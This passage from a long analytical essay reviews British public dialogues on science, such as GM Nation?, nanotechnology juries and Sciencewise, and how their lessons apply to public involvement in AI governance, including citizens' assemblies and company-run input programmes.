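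The organisers then recruit participants to reflect relevant parts of the population, without claiming that such a small group is fully representative. Participants need time to learn, question specialists and discuss the subject face to face. They should also help report their views, and the report should explain disagreements as carefully as agreements. An independent evaluator follows the process from as early as possible. Policymakers make the final decision and are responsible for explaining why they did or did not adopt the results.

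These rules address several failings of GM Nation? and NanoJury UK. Recruiting participants limits self-selection, the link to policy gives the dialogue a purpose, and the duty to explain should prevent the lack of response that followed the nanotechnology jury. But the rules are guidance, to be followed "as far as practicable", and a commissioner can satisfy them without changing anything, as long as it explains why.

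Pallett and Chilvers, in *STS and democracy co-produced?*, found that ten of the 13 public dialogues active between 2005 and 2010 closely followed one model. Small groups in different regions met experts and then came together for a final workshop. The organisers preferred people with little prior interest in the subject, which kept campaigners from dominating but also excluded patients and others who knew it well. Large market research companies won much of the work, and one independent practitioner complained that the system had "obliterated all the rest of the range of different approaches".

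The format of public dialogues later became more flexible. In 2013 the research council for biology ran a dialogue on bioenergy with shorter sessions, a deck of cards in place of long briefings, and some meetings without professional facilitators, so that scientists and community groups could run their own. Some people involved in Sciencewise resisted the changes, but the programme eventually presented the project as a success.

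Sciencewise is still active, though its dialogues remain small. In 2025 it published one on smart data, with 72 members of the public, and another on the use of AI in policing. It also worked on ultra-processed food and the 14-day limit on human embryo research, and in November it invited bids to run a dialogue on engineering biology. Pallett and Chilvers count more than 30 dialogues from 2004 to the time they wrote, or fewer than two a year.

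### The programme's own account of its impact

Weeks cites mitochondrial donation as one of the strongest examples of lasting impact. This fertility technique uses genetic material from three people to prevent a mother from passing on mitochondrial disease. In 2012 the fertility regulator commissioned a large dialogue that gathered the views of more than 1,000 members of the public and almost 2,000 other people with an interest. The technique became legal in 2015, and in the summer of 2025 British news outlets reported that eight babies had been born free of the disease. Weeks argues that there was little controversy in 2015 because the dialogue had brought out people's ethical concerns and the regulations addressed them.

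This account's claim about regulation is plausible, and Pallett and Chilvers also list the decision among the "concrete and traceable" effects of dialogue. Its claim about public opinion is weaker because it relies on the absence of a public outcry, which was also a poor measure of success for nanotechnology. Participants in other dialogues readily accepted medical research that might cure serious diseases, so the public might have accepted mitochondrial donation without any dialogue.

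Pallett and Chilvers give two further examples: a 2014 change to the regulation of research involving animals, and a 2010 decision to fund more than 50 "low carbon communities". The influence was more modest in the second case, because the government had already committed to cutting emissions and dialogue could only help it choose how.

UKRI's *Priorities for public insight in research and innovation policy* also reports that policymakers and funders who take part in the programme are "almost universally convinced" that public insight improves their work. Their experience is some evidence, since they know what they learned. But officials who choose to commission a dialogue probably already believed in it, so this is a self-selected sample too.

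### What researchers found across the dialogues

The successes might be typical, or they might be the few cases that Sciencewise chooses to publicise. *The Future of Science Governance* (Chilvers and Macnaghten, 2011) examined what the public had told the government in 17 dialogues that Sciencewise had supported since 2005. The review was itself part of a Sciencewise project.

The 17 dialogues were sorted by purpose, with three serving two purposes. Six explored a technology early and had only loose links to any decision. Seven asked the public to weigh up options on a specific policy question, such as whether to allow certain kinds of embryo research. Seven started from a goal that the sponsor had already set, such as changing how people used energy. In those, the public had little chance to change the framing, however well the workshops went.

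Participants were generally positive about science, especially medicine, but the same concerns kept coming up. *The future of science governance* (Macnaghten and Chilvers, 2014) groups them under five headings: the purposes of science, trust, inclusion, the speed and direction of innovation, and equity. In the dialogue on synthetic biology (designing and building biological systems), people wanted to know why scientists were doing the research and what they stood to gain. One woman asked, "How can I stop a whole team of scientists doing something?" Participants in several dialogues doubted that the government would act in the public interest, although they trusted it more on health. Others worried that nanotechnology would benefit the rich, or that the police DNA database would lead to more discrimination against ethnic minorities.

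Few of these concerns are about product safety. The report on the Nanodialogues, a series of experiments by Demos, called safety "a sideshow" to the question of where companies were taking society. People had raised similar questions about GM crops, so a decade of dialogue had at least shown that these worries were not limited to one unpopular technology.

Chilvers and Macnaghten concluded that institutions had responded partly to the demand for inclusion, but much less to concerns about the purposes and speed of innovation. In the 2014 article, which also drew on 40 interviews with senior people in science policy, they called the response "highly partial". An institution can more easily hold a workshop or add a lay member to a committee than reconsider what its research is for.

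Smallman (2017), in *Science to the rescue or contingent progress?*, looked for the influence of public dialogue in the language of official documents. Smallman compared 18 reports of public dialogues from 2002 to 2011 with 12 expert reports on similar subjects and 11 policy documents, most of them government responses. Software split the texts into short segments and clustered them by which words appeared together, and Smallman then interpreted the clusters. The idea is that people who understand a subject differently will use different combinations of words to discuss it.

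In the public reports, each cluster centred on a type of technology and included hopes, risks and ethical worries together. In the expert reports, social and ethical issues formed a separate cluster, with words such as "address" and "confidence". Smallman inferred that the public saw unforeseen problems as an inseparable part of new technology, a view Smallman calls "contingent progress". Experts saw them as separate problems that more research could manage, or "science to the rescue". The policy documents matched the experts' view, and Smallman concluded that public dialogue had had little impact on policy.

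Smallman offers some tentative explanations. Policymaking may be built to handle risks that experts can measure, which leaves no obvious place for the view that a technology is acceptable only for some purposes and under some owners. Officials may take this ambivalence for resistance they need to overcome. They may also find the public less credible because participants talk about people and nature, while experts use technical language. Some policymakers doubted that the dialogues were representative. In 2006 a Commons committee on human–animal embryos said it had seen "no conclusive evidence to indicate the true state of public opinion".

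The comparison is good evidence that the government's framing did not move towards the public's, but weaker evidence about particular decisions. The public reports in Smallman's comparison include one on the 2008 healthcare dialogue. That dialogue probably did affect a decision, but a council can change which projects it funds without ministers changing how they write about science. Many of the government's documents were also replies to the expert reports, so the government may have borrowed the experts' vocabulary. The public reports end in 2011, before Sciencewise became more flexible.

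Protest may have done more than dialogue to change how science policy is framed. Chilvers and Macnaghten cite research by Brian Wynne, a leading critic of the deficit model, on how opposition to GM crops affected the research council for biology. The council reflected on why people objected and changed its view of what crop research was for. Its 2004 review of crop science favoured a wider range of research for the public good, including non-GM methods. The protesters influenced the council indirectly, without being invited to take part in a dialogue.

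In 2021 the government published *The use of public engagement for technological innovation*, a broader review that it had commissioned from the research organisation RAND Europe (d'Angelo, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021). Over 12 weeks, the reviewers examined literature from 2016 to 2020 and prepared ten case studies from several countries. They found that engagement had affected outcomes "to varying degrees", and that few exercises had been formally evaluated. An online game about the moral choices of driverless cars collected 40 million decisions but led to no formal outcome, which suggests that the number of participants is a poor guide to influence. A European project used a different game to discuss nanotechnology. The reviewers found no evidence that anyone had adopted its recommendations, but the science centres that hosted it began to use engagement more.

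### What scholars conclude

Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how science and society shape one another, helped create public dialogue and then became some of its main critics. Wynne argued that institutions use dialogue to win trust for plans they have already made, when they should be questioning their own assumptions. In a 2006 article he described them as "hitting the notes, but missing the music". On this view, better recruitment or longer workshops won't help much, because the problem lies with the institutions that receive the dialogue's findings.

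Alan Irwin, another STS scholar, emphasised that the new talk of dialogue exists alongside the old deficit model rather than replacing it. The Sciencewise dialogues support this. The programme's guidance rejects one-way communication, yet Chilvers and Macnaghten found that the dialogue on industrial biotechnology assumed that the public was confused and lacked knowledge, and aimed to build public confidence in the government. Irwin also thought that scholars spent too much time evaluating one exercise after another. *On the Local Constitution of Global Futures* adds a related problem of scale, since engagement tends to be regional or national while many of the issues cross borders.

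Pallett (2015) was somewhat more hopeful after studying Sciencewise from the inside during 2013. Pallett observed "significant instances of learning and change" there, although its practices looked rigid. This is evidence of learning within the body that promotes dialogue, but the departments that commission dialogues may be slower to learn.

Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014), in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, accept much of the criticism. Stilgoe and Wilsdon had both promoted engagement at Demos, and they concede that advocates like themselves "could be accused of over-promising". They call engagement "necessary but insufficient" for opening up science and its governance. They still support it because they believe science policy should be democratic and that a good exercise can raise questions its sponsor did not plan to ask. But they want "publicly engaged science",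 in which institutions examine their own aims as well as collecting other people's opinions. They also note that most engagement concerns universities and public bodies, although most innovation happens in companies.

These writers disagree more about what to do next than about what has happened. Wynne's criticism is a reason to reform institutions first, while Stilgoe and colleagues hope that engagement can be part of the reform. The British record partly supports both views. The healthcare dialogue shows that an institution can use what the public tells it if it is willing to, but neither Smallman nor Macnaghten and Chilvers found much evidence that dialogue creates that willingness.

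### Why influence is hard to prove

Policy has many causes, and years may pass between a dialogue and a decision. Smallman gives this as a reason for comparing general ideas instead of tracing direct links between documents. Evaluations of single dialogues are often too short to detect delayed effects on policy. One contract, listed on Find Tender as *Evaluation of a Sciencewise supported public dialogue* and signed in January 2026, pays £18,500 before tax for 17 months' work. An evaluation of that length starting in 2012 would have ended before mitochondrial donation became legal.

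Both sides can also explain away almost any result. Critics can say the government had already decided if policy matches what the public said, and supporters can say officials learned something that will matter later if it doesn't. Stilgoe and colleagues think it is "almost impossible" to say whether engagement is worth it, partly because its most important benefits may be inconvenient for the institutions that pay for it. They may be right about its overall value, but their view also suits supporters, because no evidence could count against it.

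A dialogue's effect on individual decisions should be easier to trace if the commissioner writes down beforehand what it expects to decide and why, then publishes this alongside its final decision. If EPSRC's advisers had ranked the six areas before they saw the public's ranking, nobody would need to rely on Jones's memory of how scientists felt about theranostics. This would not reveal slower changes in framing, and officials could still change their minds for other reasons. But it would take little effort, and would make it much harder for policymakers to meet their duty to explain themselves with only a polite letter.

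An independent evaluation of the whole programme is under way. Sciencewise advertised it in 2025 with a budget of £45,000 and an end date of November 2027. The evaluator's first steps included a Sciencewise survey about the programme's impact, open to people with experience of it. Their answers may help to identify learning that official documents didn't record, but the evaluator will need other evidence to find out what departments would have done without the dialogues.

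## How are these lessons used in debates about AI, and do they carry over?

In 2004, Wilsdon and Willis named AI in *See-through Science*, along with genomics and neuroscience, as a field where innovation was speeding up and raising its own ethical and social dilemmas. But they based their argument on nanotechnology, not AI.

Writers on AI have drawn different conclusions from GM crops and nanotechnology. The lessons carry over fairly well to particular uses of AI that a public body still has to approve, buy or regulate, but poorly to the general direction of the technology, which a small number of companies set.

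### Who makes the comparison

The World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) explicitly raises the question of what AI can learn from GM organisms, but answers it with lessons from nanotechnology. One came from a Greenpeace campaigner, who regretted worrying about the "ology" when people should have been working out which particular dangers were real, and thought this had probably lost them ten years. The advice suits AI because that label covers even more unrelated uses than "nanotechnology" did.

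Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation, compared nanotechnology with AI in more detail in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2023 and summarised their argument in The Conversation. By their account, people in nanotechnology feared a public backlash like the one against GM crops. The American government therefore brought activists, educators and scholars from many fields into discussions about nanotechnology's risks and benefits, and a 2003 law required it to continue doing so. They described AI development as "much more exclusionary", noting that the White House had given priority to consulting the heads of AI companies and that Senate hearings had relied mainly on technical experts.

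Maynard and Dudley are convincing about who took part. Their claim that broad engagement helped nanotechnology to thrive is weaker, because nobody knows how the field would have fared without it, and Maynard had helped to lead the work. Most participants were also experts or representatives of organisations, so the American experience is little guide to what randomly chosen citizens would add. Maynard and Dudley also recall that nanotechnology met public protests in some places, and even a bombing campaign against researchers.

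Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, was more cautious in Making Science Public's *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* (2018). Academics had expected an outcry over nanotechnology that never came, and Nerlich asked how anyone could better predict reactions to AI. Public awareness of nanotechnology had stayed low, whereas AI already had a long history of hopeful and frightening stories about robots. Nerlich proposed studying those stories before engaging the public, but added that it might already be too late. If nanotechnology escaped protest because few people were aware of it, we can't expect AI to escape protest for the same reason.

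Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, analysed 49 policy documents on AI from 2016 to 2018 and complained that AI debates made little use of what people had learned from earlier technologies. One European Parliament document argued that AI would change society so much that not even the internet could serve as a starting point. Ulnicane and colleagues offered six lessons:

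- Governments should involve civil society as well as industry, and do so openly.
- The state should reduce risks, help the public take part and mediate between interests.
- Technology should serve society's needs first.
- Countries should work together.
- Policymakers should learn from computing ethics.
- They should also learn from "responsible innovation", which asks researchers to think about the effects of their work as they do it.

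These lessons come from writing on emerging technologies in general, so they do not depend on what happened with GM crops or nanotechnology. But they are so broad that few people would disagree with them, and they are little help in choosing between a citizens' jury, a public dialogue and a law.

Other arguments for involving the public in AI do not start from these earlier cases. *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help* (Stilgoe, 2024) responds to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. Stilgoe argues that a technology this important should not be left to technology companies. He recommends citizens' assemblies, which are larger than juries and chosen by lot to resemble the population, and which deliberate and make recommendations. Stilgoe had promoted upstream engagement at Demos, but his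 argument here is about power and does not rely on GM Nation? as evidence.

### What recent exercises on AI have done

British organisers have mostly kept the public dialogue format. In September 2024, for example, the University of Cambridge's AI programme commissioned one-day workshops on AI in public services. Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer report in *AI and the Missions for Government* (2024) that 21 people took part in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge. The organisers recruited them to broadly reflect the population and paid them £180 each. Participants discussed health, policing, education and energy in groups of seven or eight, joined by AI specialists. The participants wanted AI to take paperwork off nurses and teachers without replacing human judgement. They also wanted independent regulators that included members of the public, and laws to limit technology companies' influence over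 public services.

Framing shaped what participants discussed. Many raised job losses unprompted at the start, but Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the focus on public services moved the discussion away from the subject. Someone who read only the main findings might therefore think the public cared more about paperwork than about unemployment. The organisers had also drawn up the list of issues from the Labour Party's manifesto and policy papers, though participants could add to it.

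The government supported a longer dialogue about the skills people will need as AI spreads. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) describes 13.5 hours of discussion with 45 people. Participants were often unsure whether the products they used contained AI, and generally thought producers should have to label it. The report states that its findings do not represent government views or policy.

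In March 2026, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic society and the wider public met in Edinburgh for a one-day "stakeholder assembly", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The event was not itself a citizens' assembly, but participants called for a permanent one on AI. The university wrote up the 16 recommendations itself and notes in *Governing the Future* (2026) that they are not a verbatim record.

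In 2023, a People's Panel of members of the public from across England spent a week meeting experts and following the British government's AI Safety Summit. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists the panel's first recommendation as a global governing body for AI that would include citizens.

Parliamentary committees have an advantage over all these groups because the government has a deadline for responding to their reports. It had two months to respond to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which came out in September. Public dialogues have no such deadline, only guidance that policymakers should explain what they did with the results.

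Even when governments ask for the public's views themselves, they may not act on them. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared open consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 responses. They judged none of the three governments "responsive". Colombia published its final plan six days after its consultation closed and kept the structure and content of the draft, although the ministry said it had used the comments.

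The verdict on Australia seems harsh, because its government published a reply that matched concerns to actions and set up a temporary expert group, partly in response to submissions. The study covers written comments from people and organisations that chose to send them, so it is good evidence about consultations but can't show how the same governments would treat a recruited panel that had spent days on the subject.

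### AI is already in use

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June. It is too late for an upstream debate about chatbots. AI now looks more like GM crops in 2003 than nanotechnology in 2004, though it is further along than GM crops were, since British farmers were not yet growing them commercially. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon warned that engagement may be only a token gesture when commercial commitments have already settled the important decisions.

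The case for involving people before products exist is therefore weak for AI as a whole, but it still applies to particular uses and rules. The Edinburgh participants identified several open decisions, including whether the law should require a public benefit before companies can use patient data from NHS Scotland, whether new commercial data centres in Scotland should fund a trust for the communities around them, and who is legally responsible when a clinical decision informed by AI harms a patient.

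Engaging the public late also has an advantage, because people can try the technology first. The NanoJury struggled to discuss products that did not exist, whereas people can already use chatbots. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly asked a few teachers in Kolkata to write quiz questions with ChatGPT. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples, but one teacher worried instead that if teachers across the country generated similar questions, students would learn to predict them. People who had never used ChatGPT would probably not have thought of this problem. The teachers were an informal group recruited through personal contacts, however, so their views can't be generalized to Indian teachers as a whole.

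### Companies set the direction

In 2008 a research council could ask the public about nanomedicine and act on the answer because it controlled the funding. No research council decides what the leading AI companies build. Attaching a dialogue to a funding decision still works for publicly funded research, but it leaves out most of the choices that matter in AI. The method worked because the body that asked the question had the power to act on the answer, and that condition carries over to AI, where the body has to be either a company or a government.

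In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence how AI models behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wanted methods that worked online and required each experiment to include at least 500 people. Most teams built variations on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements and software finds the points of agreement.

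Moats and Ganguly read the teams' reports and questioned members of six of the ten teams, in interviews or by email. They argue that the programme assumed participation should work at a large scale, concern one general-purpose model, take a single form, produce abstract principles, reach consensus and use representative samples. They doubt that this approach produces useful instructions. Republicans and Democrats might both agree that "the wisdom of elders is important", but the principle gives little guidance on how a chatbot should behave. Moats and Ganguly prefer smaller exercises with people who have a stake in a particular use. One team did this by working with African artists on an image generator that could credit and pay the artists whose work it drew on.

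Their criticism comes from STS, and their examples are nuclear hearings, carbon removal and self-driving cars. They do not compare AI with GM crops or nanotechnology, but like critics of the British dialogues, they complain that organisers had decided in advance what kind of answer they wanted.

OpenAI made clear that the results were not binding, and many of the teams had the impression that it wasn't very interested in them. Marci Harris, a specialist in civic technology, said that such exercises are "market research" when nothing is at stake. Landemore, who advised the programme, wrote that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

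A rival company, Anthropic, went further. It had about 1,000 Americans vote on principles for its Claude model, then trained a version of the model on the results. That version showed less bias in some areas. Companies can therefore use public input, but Stilgoe points out that these companies are interested in questions of design, not regulation. People can help decide how a chatbot should answer, much as the 2008 participants could rank six kinds of nanomedicine, but the company won't ask them whether it should build the next model. Anyone who wants the public to influence that decision needs to involve governments.

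### There is no single decision to influence

Companies developed GM crops too, but ministers could refuse to let farmers grow them. GM Nation? came late and had little influence, yet everyone knew which decision was coming. There is no equivalent decision for AI, because hospitals, police forces, schools and employers decide separately whether to use it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many British regulators deal with some of AI's harms, but no single body coordinates them.

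A national debate on whether to accept AI would therefore be a poor use of money, since nobody could carry out the verdict. The NanoJury's broader concerns had already run into this problem, because no single department was responsible for them. The Sciencewise rule that a dialogue needs a pending decision matters more for AI than it did for GM crops. If a dialogue considered whether a police force should use facial recognition, for example, the force would be the obvious recipient of its findings.

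Dividing AI into separate decisions leaves out concerns that belong to none of them. Job losses dropped out of the Cambridge dialogue for this reason. The Joint Committee raised another general question, whether AI developers should be able to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. That question is partly technical, but it also concerns who ought to pay when things go wrong, and citizens could usefully discuss it.

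A permanent citizens' assembly could take up such questions, but it would still be a small group. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes randomly selected bodies as "lossy representations" of the public, borrowing a computing term for compression that loses some detail. That is a reason to treat an assembly's conclusions as advice, as with the nanotechnology jury.

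### AI changes faster than a dialogue

The research project that included the AI skills dialogue ran from November 2023 to March 2025. The government published the dialogue report in January 2026, 26 months after the project began. GM Nation? took about 14 months from the minister's agreement to the final report, and it ended before the trial evidence arrived. The more likely problem for a dialogue on AI is that its evidence will be out of date by the time anyone reads the report.

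The speed of AI development is a strong argument against relying on a single event. It strengthens the case for the nanotechnology jurors' proposal to hold further juries at key stages, and for the Edinburgh participants' call for a permanent assembly. Some conclusions should still last longer than the products that prompted them. The Cambridge participants wanted a human to make the final decision on a diagnosis, whichever model the hospital used. They might change their minds if AI proved much more accurate than doctors, but a new version of a chatbot alone would not make their view obsolete.

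No assembly can meet quickly enough to manage an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies could help set limits in advance on what officials may do during an emergency. This is upstream engagement in a useful sense, because the limits are still undecided even though the technology is already in use.

Landemore proposes to start with something fast and improve it later. Her plan has three tiers:

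1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would then approve, amend or replace the text.

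The result would have no legal force. Landemore hopes that it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

Some evidence suggests that the early tiers are practical. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, and Meta ran online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. But even a hundred million responses could suffer from self-selection, as the GM Nation? feedback forms did. Landemore concedes that the first draft might be unrepresentative, that AI models have values of their own, which could distort the summary, and that the companies would control the models.

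The last problem seems the most serious. Few people would have trusted GM Nation? if Monsanto had compiled the feedback forms. Landemore expects the later tiers, including a global assembly convened by the United Nations, to correct the draft, but a first draft tends to determine what people debate afterwards. The plan would be stronger if an independent group of citizens wrote the questions the companies ask.

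### Engagement as a way to win acceptance

*We need to take the public with us on AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) takes its title from a remark that Scotland's public finance minister, Hannah Mary Goodlad, made at a conference in November 2026. The phrase suggests that the government has already decided what to do and wants the public to go along with it. One slogan doesn't prove that motive, but critics of the British dialogues have long suspected the same motive behind them, and the British government's 2004 science framework stated it fairly openly.

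Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, think the problem goes deeper than motives. They examined 22 documents about public-sector technology in three American places and argue that agencies record input that fits their paperwork, such as attendance figures and coded comments, but not demands to reject a system entirely, which don't fit. In Detroit, the authorities documented a full participation process on police surveillance and changed nothing. Oakland did somewhat better because a local law gave residents a formal role when the city bought surveillance technology, though the law made an exception for urgent circumstances. Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases to illustrate different forms of the problem, so the cases can't show how common it is.

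One reply is that organisers can't control what people will say. GM Nation? put public opposition on record for ministers, and the 2008 dialogue probably helped keep theranostics out of a funding call. Moats and Ganguly point to Stilgoe and Cohen, who drew on a dialogue about self-driving vehicles to discuss how to hold such discussions without treating acceptance as the goal.

This reply is weaker when participants have little chance to say no. The Cambridge dialogue ended by asking what needs to happen for AI to be developed for public benefit, which left little room for someone who would prefer a service not to use it. Participants still asked for alternatives for people who don't want AI involved. An organiser could make it easier to object by first asking whether the service should use AI at all, and by asking before signing a contract with a supplier.
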